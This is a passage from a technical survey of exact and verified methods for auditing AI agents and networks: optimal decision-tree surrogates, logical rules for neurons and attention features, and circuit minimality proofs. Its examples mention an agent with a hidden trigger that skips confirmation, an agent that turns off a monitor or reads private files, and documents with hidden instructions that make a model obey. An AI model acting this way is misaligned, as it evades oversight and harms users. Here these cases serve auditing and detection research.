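OMDT needs a complete table of states, probabilities and rewards, which few real systems have. The method in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs only a simulator. It runs every tree up to a size limit and keeps the one that reaches the goal fastest.

The program avoids most of the runs by examining earlier ones. Suppose a tree tests whether the position is at least 1, and the lowest position in its run that met this condition was 2.3. A threshold of 2 would have given the same answer at every step, and therefore the same run, so the program skips to 3. For trees of depth two that balance a pole on a cart, this reduced the number of runs from 2.2 million to 49,000 without risking missing the best tree.

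The guarantee holds only for deterministic systems, a fixed list of thresholds and the starting states tested. Run time also rises quickly with more thresholds. For trees of depth three that drive a car out of a valley, going from five to 20 thresholds per feature increased the average time from 6 to 446 seconds. Within these limits, the program can also prove that no tree of a given size performs the task.

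*SPOT* (2025), like OMDT, requires a known environment, but it replaces OMDT's single large integer program with repeated rounds of evaluating a tree and improving it. It finds optimal or nearly optimal trees on some problems where a single program fails or takes too long.

### Replacing the agent or describing it

All three programs search for a tree that performs well, and none requires information about an existing agent. OMDT would return the same tree whether the agent under audit was harmless or had a hidden trigger. Its certificate shows that no tree of that size is a better replacement for the agent, but provides no evidence about what the agent does.

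The agent from the confirmation log skips the confirmation step when the task is overdue or the user is an administrator, but not both. If skipping always lowers the return, the tree with the highest return always confirms. That tree would be a safer agent, but it matches the existing agent in only half of the logged decisions. An auditor who took it for a description of the existing agent would conclude that the agent never skips.

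Policies with nearly the same return can also behave very differently. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes a maze in which the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. Another policy takes 13.3 steps and needs only depth two. A designer might well prefer the smaller tree, but if an auditor uses it to explain an agent that follows the first policy, it is wrong wherever the two policies differ.

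VIPER does consult the agent, but its weights still favour performance. If an agent reads private files it does not need, without affecting its reward, the weights do little to make the tree include the habit. That is sensible for people who want to deploy the tree. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend VIPER to teams of agents, growing the trees together so that each accounts for the others' likely actions. They judge the trees by performance because they intend to deploy them instead of the original agents.

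### What an exact description would optimise

An auditor who wants a description needs the tree *e* that disagrees least with the agent's policy π:

$$\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \sum_s d(s)\, \mathbb{1}\big(e(s) \neq \pi(s)\big)$$

The weights *d*(*s*) add up to 1 and set how much each state counts. The auditor has to choose them, and the choice determines what the resulting fidelity means:

| Where the states come from | What fidelity measures |
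|---|---|
| The agent's own runs | How well the tree describes the agent in normal use |
| The tree's runs | How closely the tree would follow the agent if it took over |
| Runs from unusual or hostile starting points | How well the tree describes the agent under stress |

When a tree is judged on the agent's own runs, the states and the correct actions are fixed before the search begins. Finding the best small tree is then an ordinary classification problem, with logged steps as cases and actions as outputs, and a program such as STreeD can find that tree and prove that it is optimal. The same is true for stress tests. When a tree is judged on its own runs, the states change with every candidate, so the search can no longer be treated as ordinary classification. It is therefore easier to certify the tree that best describes an agent than the tree that would best replace it, provided that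 the auditor has a log or can run the agent.

Because steps from the same run resemble each other, a log of 5,000 runs with 200 steps each may give a margin of error closer to that for 5,000 independent inputs than for a million. Taking one random step from each run avoids this problem but uses less of the log.

Rare actions need extra weight. Suppose an agent turns off a monitor in 10 of 10,000 logged steps. The one-leaf tree "never turn it off" has fidelity 0.999. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, any extra leaf would add more penalty than it could remove in error, so an exact search would correctly certify the one-leaf tree as optimal. If each of the ten steps counts 1,000 times, that tree gets about half of the total weight wrong, and the search has to look for conditions that predict those steps.

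ORCAID, which Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) built for agents whose actions are amounts, such as how hard to accelerate, is the method closest to this aim. It fits trees for fidelity to the agent, measured by the average squared difference between the tree's action and the agent's. Each question in a tree can test a weighted sum of several features, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the action. ORCAID finds the questions by random trials and local improvement, so it does not certify that a tree is optimal.

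ORCAID also chooses *d* deliberately. It groups the states that the agent visits into clusters, picks clusters with equal probability, and queries the agent at points near their centres. A region that the agent rarely enters can therefore count as much as one where it spends most of its time. In a task that involves driving a car out of a valley, two rules were enough to match the agent's performance. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's surrogates were generally smaller than those of three other learners and matched the agent at least as closely.

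Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that a surrogate with a lower error does not always perform better when it takes control, because small deviations add up. If a tree has an independent 1% chance of disagreeing with the agent at each step, it has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without a disagreement. The errors do not accumulate when a tree only describes the agent, because the agent stays in control.

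### Proofs about what a tree will do

Trees are popular replacements partly because programs can verify them. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests. A solver then searched all permitted starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. Adding one question to the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle slightly. In each case, the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

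The original neural network did not fail in that position, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. So a fault in the tree may not exist in the agent, and a proof that the tree is safe does not prove that the agent is safe. To prove that, the auditor would also have to show that the tree and the agent choose the same action in every relevant state.

A tree policy that earns high returns still needs to be verified. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) selected six tree policies that kept a pole balanced almost perfectly in tests, then tried to prove that each one stays safe for 200 steps from every permitted start. None passed, and for one tree the proof reached only 27 steps.

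König and colleagues' verifier starts with a box that contains all the starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece leads to a single action, moves every piece forward one step and checks whether any has left the safe region. The pieces are slightly larger than the true sets of states, so a "safe" result is a proof but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. For two of the six trees, they confirmed the problem by finding actual failures. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure.

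VESPA uses these results to repair the tree. It traces each unsafe piece back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs there. On the valley task, 53 of 60 repair runs ended with a policy that provably reaches the goal from every start, compared with 46 of 60 when training ignored the counterexamples. On the pole task, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps before the computer ran out of memory. The proofs require a known model of the environment. Repairing a tree that was meant to describe an agent would defeat its purpose, because the repair removes faults that the agent may still have.

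### Who chooses the features of a language-model agent

A simple robot's state is a short list of numbers, while a language-model agent's state is all the text it has read and written so far, including any tool results. Someone has to turn this text into features before a tree can describe the agent.

A language model can write the questions in a decision tree. In *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), each question is a sentence, such as one about whether a patient reports a certain symptom, and a language model answers it for each text. ACT starts every node with a neutral question and shows the model which texts the question sorted correctly and incorrectly. The model revises the question several times, and ACT keeps the version with the lowest Gini impurity. ACT classifies texts instead of describing agents, but the same approach could work on an agent's log. It cannot certify that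 a tree is optimal, because nobody can list every question the model might have written.

An auditor could choose the questions before searching for a tree. Suppose people and a language model together write 200 yes-or-no questions, and a model answers them for 10,000 logged steps, giving two million answers. STreeD could then find the best tree of depth three in minutes at most. That tree would be proven optimal only for those questions and the answers the model gave. If the model gets each answer wrong 2% of the time, independently, the two-question tree that would fit the confirmation log perfectly with correct answers would score only about 96%.

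Whoever writes the questions can limit what the search can find. If the developer leaves out whether the user is an administrator, an exact search of the confirmation log would correctly certify that no tree built from the remaining questions has a fidelity above 0.60, but the auditor would still miss the trigger. The auditor should therefore write the questions, or at least be able to add some.

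### Exact rules for retrieved documents

For one kind of language-model system, the features are obvious. A retrieval system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, look for rules such as "whenever document 2 is included, the model recommends an ineffective treatment". A set of documents *R* forms a rule if

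$$\forall\, t \subseteq S: \; R \subseteq t \;\rightarrow\; O\big(M(t)\big) = 1$$

Here *S* is the set of retrieved documents, *M*(*t*) is the model's answer when it receives only the documents in *t*, and *O* is a user-defined test, such as whether the answer recommends an ineffective treatment. This resembles the explanations of single decisions in the previous section, with documents in place of input values. The program also finds the corresponding rules about leaving documents out.

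The search starts with all the documents and removes them step by step. If the answer fails the test for a set of documents, no subset of that set can be a rule, so the program skips them all. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, but in tests on factual questions the program found every rule about including documents in about 500 runs of the model, and every rule about leaving them out in about 250. Beyond ten documents, the number of combinations soon becomes impractical.

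The resulting rules are valid and irreducible, but only for one question and one set of retrieved documents. The program also runs each combination only once, and a model that generates words partly at random might answer differently the next time. If another language model carries out the test *O*, the test result can vary too. Rorseth and colleagues therefore used a simulated model with no randomness as a comparison.

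They also describe a shortcut for larger sets. In their case study, a safety researcher has 50 documents with hidden instructions and wants to know which combinations make the model obey. A script tests the documents in groups, discards groups that appear in no rule and divides the rest. After at most 78 runs, it finds that documents 8 and 44 together are enough to make the model obey. This is a useful lead, but the guarantee is weaker because the script tried only a few of the about 280 trillion combinations that contain both documents.

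### Surrogates fitted to agent logs

*Pando* (2026) tests whether an auditor, itself a language model, can recover a rule that a fine-tuned language model is known to follow. The auditor sees ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's outputs and proposes a rule for that model's behaviour. Another model applies the proposed rule to the remaining inputs, and the researchers also check whether the rule names the right input fields. One comparison method takes a vote among sampled decision trees that fit the ten examples. An exact search for an optimal tree would be of little use here, because many different trees can fit ten examples perfectly.

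A brief search found no published work that fits a provably optimal tree or rule list to the logs of a language-model agent. *Learn then Bet* (2026) concerns interpretable rules for deciding when to intervene in an agent's work, whereas a surrogate has to reproduce what the agent does. Programs such as CORELS and STreeD could already fit optimal rule lists or trees to an agent's log once someone has turned it into a table.

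## Logical rules that describe neurons and features

Researchers with access to a neural network's internals also write rules for its parts, such as a single neuron in an image classifier. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced a way to write these rules as logical formulas. It describes one neuron with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

### Matching a formula to a neuron

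The method needs images in which people have labelled each region with concepts such as "table", "blue" or "dining room". A pixel can have several labels, because a blue table has a colour as well as a name, and a scene label such as "dining room" covers the whole image. For each neuron, a program marks the pixels where the neuron's activation is in the top 0.5% for the dataset. It then looks for the formula that is true in as nearly as possible the same places. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

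$$\mathrm{IoU}(L,N) = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

Here *N* is the set of pixels where the neuron fires and *L* is the set where the formula is true. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

In this invented example, a neuron fires at 80 pixels:

| Region | Pixels | Pixels where the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Tables in dining rooms | 50 | 40 |
| Chairs in dining rooms | 50 | 30 |
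| Rest of dining rooms | 200 | 0 |
| Tables elsewhere | 50 | 0 |
| Chairs elsewhere | 150 | 0 |
| Lamps elsewhere | 20 | 10 |

"Table" is true at 100 pixels, and the neuron fires at 80 pixels, 40 of which are "table" pixels. The union has 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 40/140 = 0.29, the highest for any single concept. A greedy search therefore starts with "table". It adds "AND dining room", which raises the score to 40/90 = 0.44, and then "OR lamp", which raises it to 50/100 = 0.50. The best formula with three concepts is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", which scores 70/110 = 0.64. Greedy search misses it because "table OR chair" includes many chairs outside dining rooms and scores only 0.23. Even a beam search that keeps four candidates at each step would drop that pair, since four other pairs score higher.

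Mu and Andreas used beam search, keeping ten candidate formulas at each step, to describe the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", but the longer formula listed pitches, courts and baseball fields, which suggests that the neuron detects sports grounds in general. They inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

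With *C* concepts, three operators (AND, OR and AND NOT) and at most *n* concepts per formula, the number of formulas is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 3^{k-1} \, C(C-1)\cdots(C-k+1)$$

With 1,198 concepts and a limit of three per formula, there are about 15 billion possible formulas, including some that are logically equivalent. An ordinary beam search takes about 0.11 seconds to score a formula on a dataset of that size, so scoring all of them would take more than 50 years per neuron.

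### An exact search over formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present the first algorithm that finds the best formula and proves that it is the best. They released it in November 2025 and revised the paper in May 2026. The algorithm rests on a distinction between pixels with exactly one label and pixels with several. It rewrites the score as

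$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I_U + I_C}{|N| + E_U + E_C}$$

where *I* counts the formula's hits, meaning pixels where it is true and the neuron fires, and *E* counts its false alarms, where it is true and the neuron does not fire. The subscript *U* stands for pixels with one label and *C* for pixels with several.

The program can calculate the single-label counts for a longer formula without processing the images again. OR adds the two concepts' counts, AND gives zero because no single-label pixel has both labels, and AND NOT leaves the left side's counts unchanged. For pixels with several labels, the program can calculate only a range unless the two sides never overlap. If the neuron fires at 40 such pixels, of which "table" covers 30 and "dining room" covers 20, then "table OR dining room" covers between 30 and 40 of them, and "table AND dining room" covers between 10 and 20.

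The program also calculates an upper limit on the IoU a formula could reach if it were extended. For example, suppose a two-concept formula has 30 hits and 60 false alarms for a neuron that fires at 100 pixels, and no remaining concept could add more than 20 hits. With OR, the IoU could reach at most 50/(100 + 60) = 0.31. AND and AND NOT might remove all the false alarms but cannot add hits, so they could reach at most 30/100 = 0.30. If another formula is already known to score at least 0.35, the program can discard this one and its roughly 3,600 extensions.

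The search proceeds as follows:

1. Count the hits and false alarms of each concept.
2. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on the IoU that each concept could reach as the start of a longer formula, and put these partial formulas in a queue.
3. Take the entry with the highest upper bound. If the bound comes from totals over the whole dataset, recalculate it image by image, which is slower but more precise, and put the entry back.
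4. If the bound is already precise, extend the formula with every concept and operator, or calculate its exact IoU if it is complete.
5. Whenever the highest lower bound rises, discard every entry whose upper bound is below it. Stop when the queue is empty.

The proof covers only formulas that use each concept once and add concepts one at a time from left to right. This excludes, for example, "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". Earlier work made the same assumptions, so the comparison with beam search is fair.

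La Rosa and Gilpin timed the algorithm on 50 neurons from a ResNet image classifier, with formulas of up to three concepts and beams with five places. They also used their bounds to speed up beam search:

| Labelled images | Concepts | Do labels overlap? | Exact search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | no | 0.08 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
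| ADE20K | 847 | no | 91 seconds | 450 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Broden | 1,198 | yes | 96 minutes | 99 minutes | 2 minutes |

At 96 minutes per neuron, a layer of 512 neurons would take about 34 days on the single workstation used, while the faster beam search would take less than a day. The earlier *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also uses bounds to speed up beam search, but it guarantees only the best formula inside the beam.

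### How often beam search misses

On Broden, beam search and exact search often returned different formulas:

| Network | Neurons with different formulas | Share of these with the same IoU | Average IoU, beam | Average IoU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The averages cover only neurons for which the two formulas differ. La Rosa and Gilpin count all of these beam search results as non-optimal, but some tie with the exact result. Excluding ties, beam search missed the highest score for about 7% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet.

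Most of the differences are in the concepts themselves, and the formulas that beam search misses often contain AND or AND NOT. For one ResNet neuron, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045, while the best formula was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", at 0.051. For an AlexNet neuron, beam search returned "(road AND street) AND NOT white", at 0.028, while exact search returned "(waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor", at 0.031. A reader would take this neuron for an outdoor detector from the first formula but an indoor detector from the second.

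### The ball pit and the dining room

In some cases, the score is the same but the formulas seem to mean different things. For one neuron, the two searches returned:

- **Beam search:** (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- **Exact search:** (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The beam formula implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, and the exact formula implies that it responds to them. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so both formulas are true at the same pixels. Some images do show flowers in dining rooms, so the data can support the exception for flowers.

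La Rosa and Gilpin consider the exact formula correct because it does not attach an untested exception to ball pits. This formula is the more cautious reading of the data, but it also makes a prediction about an image that nobody has shown the network. The two formulas have the same score, so the proof of optimality gives no reason to prefer either. An auditor who cares about the difference needs to test the network on a picture of a ball pit in a dining room.

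### What an auditor would do differently

An average rise from 0.073 to 0.077 leaves most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. If the formula and the neuron marked equally many pixels, they would share 13.6% of them at an IoU of 0.073 and 14.3% at an IoU of 0.077. An auditor should not rely on either formula to predict when the neuron fires.

A small rise in IoU could still matter if it crosses a threshold. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable. In one of their examples, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", at 0.036, and exact search rearranged the same concepts into "(white AND table) OR sink", at 0.040. An auditor counting the interpretable neurons in a layer would get a different number from each search, especially for DenseNet, where the two searches' average IoUs fall on either side of the threshold.

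Differences this small may also be due to the choice of images. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derive a worst-case margin for the measured IoU. It has the same form as the earlier margin for the fidelity of trees, except that it counts only samples in which the neuron fires or the formula is true. With 15 billion formulas, it takes about 3.4 million such samples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the winner's true IoU is within 0.004 of the best. The number of pixels needed is far higher because neighbouring pixels are not independent. Comparing two particular formulas takes less data.

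Yan and colleagues also propose drawing new datasets at random from the original images, repeating the search on each, and reporting a set of likely concepts instead of one. Given enough data, the set contains the right concept with a known probability if that concept is in the vocabulary and scores clearly above the others.

The vocabulary limits every search of this kind. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for vertical rails, so no search could have returned that concept. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin use another model to label the images, which lets the user choose the concepts. An exact search over such labels would treat that model's mistakes as correct labels.

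Overlap also does not show how a neuron affects the network's output. To learn that, an auditor has to examine the weights between the neuron and the output, or change the neuron's activation and see what happens. Mu and Andreas found that their image classifier tended to be more accurate when neurons with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, the correlation was −0.60, because neurons that fit a simple formula often relied on crude shortcuts.

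One of those neurons fired when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". Beam search was enough to find this shortcut, and an auditor could confirm it by editing sentences. An auditor needs the exact algorithm to prove a negative claim, such as "no formula of up to three concepts that includes skin colour reaches an IoU of 0.10 for any neuron in this layer". That algorithm is slowest for neurons that no formula matches well. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search first and the exact algorithm only for neurons that look interpretable, but an auditor proving a negative claim cannot skip the others. Searching only for formulas that reach 0.10 should be faster, as it is for trees.

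### Rules for attention features in transformers

La Rosa and Gilpin tested only convolutional networks and left transformers, which most language models use, for future work. Their algorithm needs only tables of ones and zeros, but each activation must first be matched to a location in the input. In a convolutional network, a program can do this by enlarging the neuron's activation map to the size of the image. Text is also harder to search when nearly every input has several labels, as in the sentence-pair experiment, because the bounds are then loose and the algorithm has to examine many more formulas.

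*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features instead of neurons in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The features come from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Each feature is a pattern of activity that a sparse autoencoder picks out. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary.

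The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as "the feature is active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier". An absence rule adds an exception. For instance, one feature fires at the "com" in a web address, after "://", but much less if "twitter" also appears. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For instance, one feature responds more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

To find skip-grams, the researchers calculate two scores from the head's weights:

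$$\mathrm{value}(k) = \mathbf{d}_k^\top W_V^\top \mathbf{u} \qquad\quad \mathrm{attention}(q,k) = \mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{d}_k$$

Here *k* is an input feature at the earlier word, *q* is one at the current word, and **d** and **u** are the directions of the input and output features. The matrices *W* are the head's learned weights. The value score measures how strongly *k* promotes the output feature, and the attention score measures how strongly *q* makes the head attend to *k*.

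The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs. The program keeps the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. It ranks these 10,000 pairs by the product of their scores, or by how much each pair affects the output feature on sample text. The final description joins the top pairs with OR.

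This procedure guarantees neither optimality nor validity. It drops more than 99.99% of the pairs without bounding how much they could contribute, so a better rule may be among them. Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-grams describe most features well, though less so in later layers. A list of 100 rules is long for a human reader, and a much shorter one might describe a feature equally well.

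They also found signs of absence rules for over a quarter of features in the first layer, and for more in later layers. To test these rules, they inserted the distracting word into texts that activated the feature. The activation fell, and fell further with each added copy. This is evidence of cause and effect, which an overlap score cannot provide.

Exceptions like "twitter" are easy to miss, because people usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The researchers' scoring can miss them too, because it compares the most strongly activating texts with random inactive ones, which rarely contain a near miss such as a Twitter address. An exact search on the same data could certify a rule as optimal even though it omits the exception. To find the exception, an auditor would have to add near misses to the data.

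### How far to trust the scores

Researchers describe most features using language models instead of logical rules. One model writes a description of the feature, and another uses that description to predict where the feature is active. The accuracy of the predictions is the description's score. Several studies from 2026 question what these scores measure.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which the scoring model sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit a feature's description. In stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features, texts that did not activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marked words, compared with 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive texts, scored 0.969 without using the description. The language models scored 0.838. In a different test on ordinary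 text without such cues, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real description and 0.013 when it used another feature's description. The descriptions therefore contain information, but a high score on the stored tests is not evidence that they do.

Scores also depend on arbitrary choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random sample, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. On several measures, the ten best-explained features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another little more than they would by chance. An auditor who picks features by score should therefore repeat the scoring on new samples.

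The features themselves may be poor units to explain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. *DECODE* (2026) describes another fault, called absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in arbitrary cases, where a different feature activates instead. Each feature looks clean when examined alone, so a better description of either one would not reveal the problem.

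These uncertainties are often larger than the gap between beam search and exact search, so an auditor will usually learn more from new inputs than from a proof of optimality. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) matches features to human labels and checks each match with synthetic pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a dining room with and without a ball pit.

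## Circuits and the proof that no smaller one suffices

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that many behaviours come from several components interacting across layers. A formula for one neuron does not explain these interactions, so researchers look for circuits that do. They usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to read. A proof that no smaller circuit suffices would show that a circuit is the shortest explanation of this kind, but many safety claims also depend on what the rest of the network can do.

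### How researchers find a circuit

To find a circuit, a researcher treats the network as a graph whose nodes may be neurons, attention heads or image filters, and whose edges are the connections between them. The researcher collects inputs on which the network shows the behaviour and chooses a way to measure it, such as the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. A program then removes components, keeping those the behaviour needs.

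ACDC, a program from 2023, removes one component at a time and puts it back if the measure changes too much. EAP-IG (2024) is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge, then keeps the edges with the highest estimates. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAP-IG the state of the art among methods that intervene on the network. Neither program proves that its circuit works on new inputs or that no smaller one exists.

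Researchers usually remove a component by replacing its activation, which is called patching. The new value may be zero, the component's average, or its value on a different input, and this choice can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital. A researcher who tried only zeros might have reported them as a circuit for capitals.

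### Four grades of minimality

"Minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four grades and illustrate them with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six nodes:

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ |
| *v*₆ | always 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Nodes *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, which leaves *x*₂. A circuit is valid here if it still outputs *x*₂ for every input when all nodes outside it are set to 0.

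| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No valid circuit has fewer nodes | *v*₁ |

The whole network meets the weakest requirement because removing *v*₁ changes the output, even though *v*₆ does nothing. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this requirement with the first five nodes, but those five are also locally minimal.

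In the circuit of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, the last two nodes can be removed together, because *v*₁ gives the right output alone. But removing only *v*₂ makes the output wrong, because nothing then cancels *v*₃. A researcher who tests nodes one at a time would therefore conclude that the behaviour needs all three.

### What greedy removal guarantees

The usual greedy algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through the components in a fixed order, permanently removing each one if the remaining circuit is still valid. In the example, it can remove only *v*₆, whatever the order, because removing any other single node changes the output. It returns a five-node circuit even though a one-node circuit is valid, and a second pass would not help.

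The algorithm gets stuck because adding a node can make a valid circuit invalid. Node *v*₁ alone is a valid circuit, but *v*₁ and *v*₂ together are not. If validity is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, a single greedy pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit. One pass over the input values is enough for abductive explanations for the same reason.

Hadad and colleagues prove that validity is monotonic under a stricter test than patching with zeros. For every input in a region, the circuit must match the network whatever values the removed components take, as long as inputs from a second region that includes the first can produce those values. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its range of permitted values with the correct one, which was already in that range, so there are fewer cases to check and a valid circuit stays valid. The proof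 also requires that any permitted value of one component can occur with any permitted value of another. Real networks need not meet this condition, since two neurons that read the same pixels often rise and fall together.

Stronger minimality guarantees require more checks. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks, while one greedy pass takes 72. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed takes up to 2,628 checks and guarantees local minimality even without monotonicity.

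### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, as with *v*₂ and *v*₄. Hadad and colleagues bound the smallest size using blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one from every valid circuit. When validity is monotonic, a group is a blocking set if the rest of the network is not a valid circuit, which takes only one check.

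The program collects blocking sets, starting with the smallest, and uses a solver to find the smallest group of components that includes at least one member of each. This group is called a minimum hitting set. No valid circuit can be smaller, because every valid circuit must include a member of each blocking set. If the hitting set is a valid circuit, it is the smallest one.

In an invented network with components *a* to *e*, the search might go as follows:

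| Size of blocking sets searched | New blocking sets found | A minimum hitting set | Is it a valid circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*a*} | {*a*} | no |
| 2 | {*b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*} | {*a*, *c*} | no |
| 3 | {*b*, *d*, *e*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | yes |

The smallest circuit has three components. If the program had stopped after the second row, it would still have proved that every valid circuit has at least two components. We would then know that a greedy circuit of three components is at most one larger than necessary.

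Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of handwritten digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as large as the lower bound, which proved that greedy search had found a smallest circuit. The hitting-set method was the slowest they compared.

### What verification changed

The main experiments tested validity. Hadad and colleagues required that

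$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

*f*(*G*) is the full network's score for the correct class, or its whole output if it predicts a number, and *f*(*C*) is the same quantity for the circuit. *Z* contains every slightly altered version of a few chosen images, and δ is the tolerance. To check the condition, the program joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, which can check whole regions of inputs at once, then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within δ of each other.

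The researchers ran the same greedy algorithm twice for each group of three images. One run checked each removal only on the three images, and the other verified it for the whole region around them. Both runs set removed components to zero.

| Task | Components in the network | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time for a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
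| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held, as the method guarantees. The sampled circuits took less than a second each. In a related test, the removed components could take any values they have in the region. Verified circuits for CIFAR-10 in that test took 90 minutes on average and kept about 66 of the 72 filters, which hardly simplifies the network.

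Validity made the difference in these results, not minimality. Both versions searched in the same way, and patching with zeros does not make validity monotonic, so neither guaranteed a subset-minimal circuit. The sampled circuits were smaller on average in all four tasks. Some of the components that made the verified circuits larger were needed to keep the outputs close across the region.

Three images are a weak test, however, and a sampled search that also tried a thousand altered versions of each image would probably do better. The result also depends on what counts as agreement. When the digit circuits only had to keep the correct class far enough ahead of the runner-up, 73% of the sampled ones held. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and the verified ones 12.0, so requiring a proof of validity could more than double the length of the explanation.

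The size of the input region also matters. When each pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.005, 46% of sampled circuits remained valid across the region, and verified circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. At 0.05, no sampled circuit remained valid, and verified circuits averaged almost 29 neurons, nearly the whole network. An auditor who asks for validity over a wide region may get a proof about a circuit too large to be a useful explanation.

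### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

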